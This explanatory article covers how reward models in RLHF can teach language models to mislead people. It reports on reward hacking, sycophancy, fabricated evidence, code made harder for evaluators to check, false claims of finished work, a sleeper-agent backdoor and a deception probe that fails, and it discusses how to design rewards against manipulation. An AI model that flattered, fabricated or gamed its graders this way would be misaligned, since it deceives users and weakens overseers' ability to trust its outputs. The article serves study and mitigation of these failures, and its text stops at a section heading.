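# Designing reward models to reduce manipulative behaviour in language models trained with human feedback

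## How can a reward model teach a language model to manipulate?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers show people pairs of answers and train a second model, the *reward model*, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model, called the *policy*, so that its answers score highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a scoring rule, such as giving tactful advice or choosing between two poems.

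A reward model predicts people's approval, and people sometimes approve of an answer because it is long, sounds certain or agrees with them. A language model trained to maximise predicted approval can therefore drift towards answers that win people over without being right or useful. This is manipulation in a first, loose sense, and it can arise even when the designers of the training run did not intend it.

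### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned to continue text. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Instruction tuning trains it on example questions and answers so that it learns to reply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the recipe for OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT as the standard one: instruction tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, a reward model trained on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Most pipelines now add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and use RLHF for much of what a program can't check.

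The comparisons are simple. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, while an answer with a lead of 0.5 wins about 62% of the time and one with a lead of 2 wins about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This formula doesn't include the rater's reasons for choosing an answer, so if the chosen answers tend to be both more accurate and longer, the reward model can learn to give higher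 scores for either property.

The justification for turning raters' choices into a single number is also weaker than it looks. *Lecture 8* in Lambert's course on RLHF traces it to a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that one utility function can represent preferences that obey certain axioms. Raters' preferences break most of these axioms because they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the choice is complex (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A).

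In the last stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the high scorers. To stop the policy wandering too far from a model that already works, developers subtract a penalty:

maximise: average r − β × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started, so optimisation is stronger.

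This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Both terms are averages over the new policy's answers, so they combine into the average of r − β log(new/old). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(new / (old × exp(r/β))). Apart from a constant, that is the KL divergence between the new policy and a reweighted copy of the old one, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. Hence:

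new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula makes it possible to calculate what a scoring error does.

### What designers want, what raters approve, what the model predicts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward measures whether an output is what the designers actually want, such as a correct program. Experts without a time limit can determine it, but they are too expensive to use for large-scale training. The human reward is an individual rater's verdict, typically given under time pressure. The rater may take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or wordy. The trained reward, usually the reward model's score, automatically approximates that verdict and is what training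 maximises.

In a pilot study by Wen and colleagues, people judging computer programs wrote only 2.4 tests each on average, and the tests were simple. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to count a program as correct if it passes the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the human verdicts at 0.49. Judged by agreement with humans, the usual standard, the two-test reward was therefore a better model than actual correctness, even though it does not measure whether a program handles hard cases.

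A reward model can favour bad answers because it mispredicts its raters or because the raters themselves are wrong. In the first case, it may give high scores to text that any of the raters would reject. Lambert's *Lecture 9* shows a policy that kept repeating the word "Javascript". Such failures are easy to spot. In the second case, the reward model can predict the raters perfectly and still favour bad answers, and a person checking the result is likely to approve it too. Manipulation mostly arises in this second way, and Wen and colleagues observed it in experiments with human evaluators.

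Raters also make mistakes when they can't see everything the model does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an agent that carries out tasks in a user's terminal while the human evaluator sees only a log of the output. If the agent suppresses signs of failure, the evaluator overrates it, so RLHF can reinforce the suppression. If evaluators instead distrust a quiet log, RLHF can reinforce needlessly verbose logging that they would rather not read.

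In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show how raters' errors get into a reward model's scores in the case of sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. If the Bradley-Terry form describes the raters correctly, the learned reward favours agreeing answers on average if and only if the raters do. The raters' leaning is measured as the average log-odds that they pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one.

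Counting wins can mislead, because a few strong preferences, whether for agreement or correction, can outweigh many weak ones in the average score. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where they face an excellent correction. The average log-odds of agreement winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average even though agreeing answers win most of the comparisons.

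### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Writing about British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF, the measure is the trained reward, or *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *true reward*. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats reward hacking as Goodhart's law under strong optimisation pressure.

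Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward also does well on new examples, as long as the reward model scores them. Lambert's lecture describes reward hacking as a fault of measurement, and ordinary checks can miss it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and validated almost anything users wrote, and withdrew it three days later. The update's training had used a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline benchmarks had looked good, and users in the trial had preferred the new version.

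Designers cannot generally expect to find a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward. Finding such a proxy would already solve most of the problem.

### A small error under growing pressure

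In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, one honest and one misleading, and the starting model gives each half the time. The reward model scores the honest answer 1.0 and the misleading one 1.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap fits raters who chose the misleading answer 62% of the time, a mild preference that a casual audit could easily miss.

A reward model that gives weight to honesty can still score a misleading answer above an honest one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes an imperfect reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability and s is a spurious feature, a property that raters rewarded although it does not make the answer better. Suppose s measures polish and α is one half, so that acceptability and polish have equal weight. An honest answer with q = 1 and s = 1 then scores 1.0, while a misleading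 answer with q = 0 and s = 3 scores 1.5 because of its extra polish.

Now apply the optimum. Training multiplies the odds of the misleading answer by exp(0.5/β).

| β | Misleading share, starting at 50% | Average proxy reward | Average true reward (q) | Misleading share, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1.25 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 1 | 62% | 1.31 | 0.38 | 8% |
| 0.25 | 88% | 1.44 | 0.12 | 28% |
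| 0.1 | 99% | 1.50 | 0.01 | 89% |

At β = 1, the policy gives the raters' preferred answer 62% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred it. At β = 0.25, it gives that answer 88% of the time. The proxy reward rises as β falls, so a developer watching only that number would think training was going well. A score that is slightly too high and an optimiser that follows it are enough to produce this result, without any goal of deceiving anyone or any model of the user's mind.

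The last column accounts for the starting model, since reweighting can only multiply the probabilities of answers that model already gives. A misleading answer that starts at 5% needs much more optimisation pressure to become dominant than one that starts out more common, and an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the change in how often any trait appears equals the covariance, under the starting model, between the trait and exp(r/β), divided by a normalising constant. Under weak optimisation, the sign of the change depends on which kind of answer has the higher average score. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers dominate, so a few misleading answers with very high scores can make misleading answers more common even if they score lower on average.

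They also tested the prediction on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of the prompts. Because the model was told which kind of reply to write, this figure is better evidence about the reward models than about everyday conversation. But when the group used a reward model to select among a different model's ordinary answers, stronger selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Optimisation spreads scoring errors, but it also spreads good behaviour where the scores are right, so simply weakening it would lose some of that good behaviour.

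### Best-of-N, PPO, GRPO and DPO

Experiments on reward models apply this pressure in several ways.

*Best-of-N* samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the language model. In the example above, the misleading answer is selected 75% of the time with N = 2 and 94% with N = 4. These rates would be the same if its lead were 0.01 instead of 0.5, because only the ranking matters.

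*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) trains the policy on answers it has just generated. A second network predicts the score at each point in the text, and PPO raises the probability of choices that score higher than predicted. A clipping rule limits how much each update can change the policy.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, usually dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. When the scores are close together, that division can magnify trivial differences between answers. Lambert notes that many adaptations for reasoning tasks also switch off the KL penalty, so β no longer limits how far the model drifts from the reference model.

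*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on a fixed set of answer pairs, without a separate reward model or newly sampled answers. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The log ratio of the trained model's probability for an answer to the starting model's, multiplied by a constant β, acts as an implicit reward, so the model learns any bias in the raters' choices directly.

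### Two errors, only one of which more data can cure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of over-optimisation in 2023. Human judgements were too expensive to collect throughout training, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and optimised against the proxies. As Lambert's lecture recounts, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With larger proxies, the gold score peaked later and fell more gently.

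Aouad and colleagues have since studied the effect of the amount of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain in true reward grew roughly as √min(K, log M), where K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on this gain by only about 40%. A working rule for developers is to let K grow in step with log M, since a policy that moves further risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

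In both studies, though, the gold model that supplied the labels also defined the true reward, so the labels could be few or noisy but not systematically biased. Human raters' labels can be, and Shapira and colleagues find that this bias persists even with unlimited data because it is in the comparisons themselves. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters under the same conditions would only make the estimate of that bias more precise.

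## Does ordinary RLHF make models mislead people?

A bias in raters' judgement leads to manipulation only if a model learns to exploit it during training and people are then misled by the model's answers. Wen and colleagues tested both steps by training language models with RLHF and having people spend about 150 hours judging answers from before and after the training. Most earlier studies had induced deception on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive or by training it on malicious examples. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would also produce misleading answers, an outcome they called "unintended sophistry".

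### The experiment

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. The first, QuALITY, has reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They cut each question down to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second, APPS, has hard programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

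The models were Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. Each had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. Both were first trained to imitate worked examples and then trained with PPO.

For QuALITY, the researchers trained two reward models: a task-specific one on 8,525 examples of people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and a general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used the simulated reward for passing the two easiest tests.

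The human evaluators were better than the average rater. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question with access to the passage. For APPS, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. After a trial round, the researchers excluded people who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

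| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human approval, the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct, rose in all three settings, while actual correctness barely changed. The last column gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, to make the comparison fair. This rate rose by 24.1 points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on APPS. Evaluators would have approved about 30 out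 of 100 wrong programs before training and about 48 after it.

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance on a two-option question. Greater persuasiveness doesn't seem to explain all of this. About half of the QuALITY answers were wrong, so a 24-point rise in the share of wrong answers accepted should by itself have raised overall approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by 6, which suggests that evaluators also rejected more correct answers.

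The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two QuALITY settings and for 90% of those judging programs, so a few gullible evaluators could not have produced the result. Evaluators also tried just as hard after RLHF. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes in both conditions, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

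### How the answers misled people

On QuALITY, the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model could switch from defending one option to defending the other within the same argument. After RLHF, it defended one option throughout and cited statistics or passages that looked relevant. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because a "statement and statistics" supported it, though the model had fabricated the statistics.

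RLHF changed the programs in ways that made their errors harder for evaluators to find. Evaluators often began by looking for code likely to crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. The model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic resorted to writing three to five tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.1% of the official tests, but its clear layout let an evaluator spot a missing condition. The program from after RLHF passed only 32.6% of the official tests but passed all three of the evaluator's own.

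The reward used two easy official tests per problem, and the tests that evaluators later made up were not part of training. What the model learned from the official tests still carried over to the evaluators' tests, so in learning to exploit a proxy for human evaluation, the model also learned to mislead the evaluators.

### A control run and a failed detector

To test whether reinforcement learning itself caused the effect, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the oracle reward, which was given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, human approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards. Most of the effect therefore came from the choice of reward.

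The comparison is better controlled for programs than for reading questions. On APPS, the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass. On QuALITY, the oracle reward ignored the argument, so the model was not trained to make its arguments persuasive. Evaluators found them unconvincing and often chose "not sure".

The researchers also tried to catch the misleading outputs with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. An earlier probe had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write flawed code whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's builders recorded the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers when asked whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference as a detector. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that it rated a random flawed program as more suspicious than a random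 sound one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to the method and searched for the best settings, but the probe did no better than chance on their RLHF-trained model. A detector that works on deliberately planted deception may therefore miss deception that emerges during ordinary training. The probe may have failed because a sleeper agent's activations reflect whether its trigger is present, while a model that has gradually learned to write plausible code may not represent internally whether a program is wrong.

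### How ordinary was the training?

The main challenge to these results is to the claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment and found that their retrained QuALITY models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They traced this to the published code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They then used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question.

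The reward models had even less information, receiving only the question, the two options and the model's argument, with none of the story. When a policy usually can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, training can improve little except how convincing the policy sounds.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model, this time giving both models the whole story. They switched to Llama 3.1 because it accepts longer texts, and they also had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The decline in the original run therefore depended on the older model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

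Wen and colleagues replied that they limited information by design, because human evaluators also work with incomplete information. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since hurried raters are normal in RLHF and nobody can check a long story properly in three minutes. It is a weaker defence of cutting the policy's input, because a developer would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about.

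Chandna and colleagues used no human evaluators in their rerun, so they did not measure whether people now accept the model's wrong answers more readily. At 72% accuracy, the model still answers more than a quarter of the questions incorrectly. The rerun also covered only one of the three settings. On APPS, they found that the original code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. But the APPS reward was based on running each program against real tests, so it carried some information about correctness. The programming result therefore looks more reliable than the reading result, although nobody has yet repeated it with the faults removed.

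In both tasks, Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only for a verdict of right or wrong, and did not vary their skill or time. More expert evaluators, or evaluators who gave feedback on individual steps, might have been harder to mislead. The study also tested only two older 7-billion-parameter models, so it provides little evidence about the size of the effect in current systems. Those systems make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but may also argue more skilfully for the mistakes they do make.

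A different experiment also suggests that RLHF makes models more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). After RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. All four kinds of misleading language became more frequent on a benchmark called Marketplace. These results describe the text a model produces, so they don't replace Wen and colleagues' measurement of how often people reach the wrong verdict.

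### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback has rewarded deployed models for misleading people, but they attribute those cases to feedback from users rather than paid annotators. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented example.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May 2025 it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in which it wrote that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

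OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

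A small example shows how a new signal can do this without any change to the old one. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 1.0. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not disclosed its own.)

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
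| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The ranking flips once the thumbs signal has more than 40% of the weight. Below that, the new signal narrows the gap without changing which answer ranks first, so a test with a low weight could make it look harmless. Several changes that are harmless on their own could also add up to a flip. The thumbs signal is still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a developer who removed the signal would lose that information.

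### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Its ongoing research on related problems, including emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm users who mean well.

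The favourable user trial was an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results. It was weak evidence because the company judged A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If users give more thumbs-up clicks to answers that agree with them, a model trained on those clicks will tend to do well in a test that counts them. An independent check would have had to measure something else, such as whether the advice was sound.

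Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically mention sycophancy. Their impressions conflicted with good metrics, and OpenAI chose to rely on the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company clearly saw the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

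OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including deception and hallucination, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier post, it had said it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using their feedback. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

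The account is limited evidence about causes. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no training runs that removed one change at a time, and no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before and after the update. The company knows its own training process better than any outsider, but without those results outsiders can't check whether the thumbs signal caused most of the shift or only a little of it.

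### Sycophancy as a reward signal

OpenAI next used training to reduce sycophancy. It explained in its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) that a system prompt is easy to change but affects answers less than training does. For GPT-5, it scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ChatGPT traffic and used the score as a reward signal.

On an offline test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users with the fast version than with GPT-4o. The A/B result is more informative because it comes from real conversations and measures sycophancy directly rather than inferring quality from clicks. However, OpenAI did not explain how it scored sycophancy or whether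 it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it used the same method for both, part of the improvement could come from answers that score better without being less sycophantic. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the new reward.

In the same document, OpenAI acknowledged a wider version of the problem that Wen and colleagues had studied. It wrote that models may learn to be overconfident or to "trick" fallible graders because success earns a high reward. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have done things it had not done. In training GPT-5, the company set impossible tasks, for example by disabling a tool the model needed, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. In a test with broken browsing tools, the reasoning version of GPT-5 answered deceptively 11% of the time, against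 61% for o3. On coding tasks, the rates were 17% and 47%. These are again comparisons between different models, but a developer can check this behaviour against a record of what the model did.

Later documents give more attention to related risks. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. The company's August 2026 card for its updated ChatGPT models, *GPT-5.6*, includes long conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw out bad responses. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of the larger new model's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI described the results as largely comparable. The card doesn't measure sycophancy separately, so it can't show whether the gains reported for GPT-5 have lasted, and a model that avoids encouraging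 dependence may still tell users that a bad plan is a good one.

OpenAI also has a way to test a new model on realistic conversations before any user sees it. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI took real conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and labelled the results automatically to estimate how often the model produced disallowed content. The same method could measure sycophancy without relying on users' approval, if the automatic labels were accurate.

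### What the two cases establish

Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after training and checked people's verdicts against known answers. They can therefore attribute the rise in errors to the training they used, but there is dispute about how closely that training resembled normal practice. That dispute doesn't apply to GPT-4o, which came out of a leading company's usual process and went into a product with 500 million weekly users. However, while OpenAI explained why it thought the model had changed, it did not report how many people came away with a false belief or took bad advice.

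Evaluator judgments and user ratings also fail in different ways. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were looking for the right answer and earned more if they found it, so approving a wrong answer was a mistake. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer may be accurately reporting that they liked it. More time or better tools could help the evaluators, but would do little for user ratings, where the problem is treating enjoyment as a measure of quality.

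RLHF does not always make models more misleading. The same general method raised accuracy on QuALITY by 23 points when both the policy and the reward model had access to the full story. The evidence that RLHF produces misleading answers is strongest for cases where training rewards approval and gives too little weight to whether the answer deserved it, either because the reward model lacks the information to judge this or because other signals outweigh that information.

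## What exactly should the reward discourage, and how is it written down?

Before a reward can discourage manipulation, someone has to decide which answers count as manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers people facts and reasons and leaves them free to weigh the evidence. Manipulation changes a belief or choice by bypassing a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

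On this definition, manipulation can harm people in two ways. The process harms them by undermining their ability to decide for themselves, even if the attempt fails. The outcome can also harm them if it leads them to believe or do something against their interests. The researchers therefore measure *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative cues, separately from *efficacy*, whether people's beliefs and choices change.

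### Propensity and efficacy in an experiment

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100. Some then talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues in one version, and in another gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards with arguments that leaned one way. Everyone then rated their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

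An AI judge searched the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about a person's surroundings, sowing doubt about their own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

The share of people who switched sides, among those who started out opposed, was as follows:

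| Topic | Cards | Model with goal only | Model told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model used cues more than three times as often when told to, but the difference in switching was not statistically significant. On health, the instruction did affect switching. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning an out-group and sowing doubt about people's surroundings were associated with more. These correlations don't show that any cue caused the change.

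A reward that reduces the number of cues could therefore leave the model's influence on people much the same. Penalising efficacy alone would also be a mistake, because efficacy includes changes of mind produced by good arguments, so the penalty would discourage useful advice.

### Is padding manipulation, or only a bias?

Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as deliberate. A policy that pads its answers because hurried raters approved long ones may have no intention of its own, so it is unclear whether padding and overconfidence count as manipulation under their description.

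Some definitions don't require intent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts a system's message as manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system because the message bypassed their deliberation, gave them a faulty belief or other mental state, or put them under pressure. For a trained model, the benefit can be a higher reward. The definition therefore covers padding that leads a rater to approve an answer without checking it, but not a mistake that earns no reward.

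*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) favours the philosopher Klenk's "indifference" criterion, under which influence is manipulative if its user or designer chose it because it works, and not to show people reasons. For example, software may test several versions of a web page and automatically keep the one that sells most. The resulting page may be manipulative even if its owner didn't want to trick anyone. RLHF selects answers in a similar way.

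Both definitions may be too broad. The first can cover a joke that briefly misleads its listener, and under the second, all generative AI could count as manipulative.

Other researchers separate an incentive to manipulate from an intention to do so. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, attribute intent to a system only if its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how an action affects an objective. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, class most current sycophancy as a side effect of training. They point out that the same false sentence about a supplement's benefits could come from ignorance, a learned habit of agreeing, or a goal of keeping the user engaged. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that if the training objective already explains a behaviour, that behaviour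 is not evidence that the model has a further goal of its own.

Overconfidence can also come from indifference to the truth, which differs from both honest error and lying. In *Machine Bullshit*, an assistant answered shoppers' questions about products whose features only it could see. When its information didn't cover the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it still claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. *Machine Bullshit* also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that the model had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. The paper's index of this indifference is 1 − |c|, where c is the correlation between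 the model's beliefs and its claims. An honest speaker has a c near 1 and a consistent liar has a c near −1, so both score close to 0, while a speaker who ignores the truth scores close to 1.

In reward design, whether a model intends to mislead matters less than whether its output misleads anyone. Shi and colleagues expect misleading habits that arise as side effects to respond to changes in the training signal, whereas deception in pursuit of a goal would also require limits on the model's objectives. If the reward taught a model to pad its answers, changing the reward is a sensible remedy in either case. Padding a correct answer mostly wastes the reader's time, but padding that gets a wrong answer accepted leaves the reader with a false belief.

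### Penalties and caps

The simplest specification subtracts a penalty for a measured feature:

new score = r − λ × feature

Suppose a correct answer of 300 words scores 2.0 and a wrong answer of 100 words scores 1.5. With a penalty of 0.1 per 100 words, the scores become 1.7 and 1.4, so the correct answer still scores higher. Raising the penalty to 0.4 per 100 words changes the scores to 0.8 and 1.1, which puts the wrong answer ahead.

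The weight λ sets how the feature trades off against everything else in the score, but not how much of the feature is acceptable. A developer could set that limit with a cap, for example by requiring that a detector of false urgency fire on no more than 5% of answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a rule of this kind for safety violations, with a penalty proportional to max(average cost − d, 0), where d is the permitted level. With a 5% cap, if the detector fires on 8% of answers, the penalty applies to the excess of 3 percentage points, and if it fires on 4%, there is no penalty.

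Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for stating non-negotiable requirements as caps, partly because anyone can check whether a model meets a stated level. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement too, but can pass for routine tuning. They illustrate the approach with a weight that adjusts itself during training:

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (measured rate − cap))

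The weight rises while the model exceeds the cap and falls once it is below it.

A cap can also select a compromise that no fixed penalty would. Suppose a developer has three trained models to choose from. The first has a reward of 10 and a detection rate of 20%, the second has 6.8 and 5%, and the third has 6 and 0%. A 5% cap on the detection rate selects the second. No fixed penalty does, because a penalty below 0.2 per percentage point selects the first and a penalty above 0.2 selects the third.

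Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit softer preferences. Brevity looks like one, while not inventing evidence is closer to a requirement. They also accept that a model can meet a cap in training and exceed it on new data. A cap on an average allows all the violations to fall on one group of users. It also limits only the manipulation that the detector finds, and the detector may miss some.

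### Contrast pairs and required rankings

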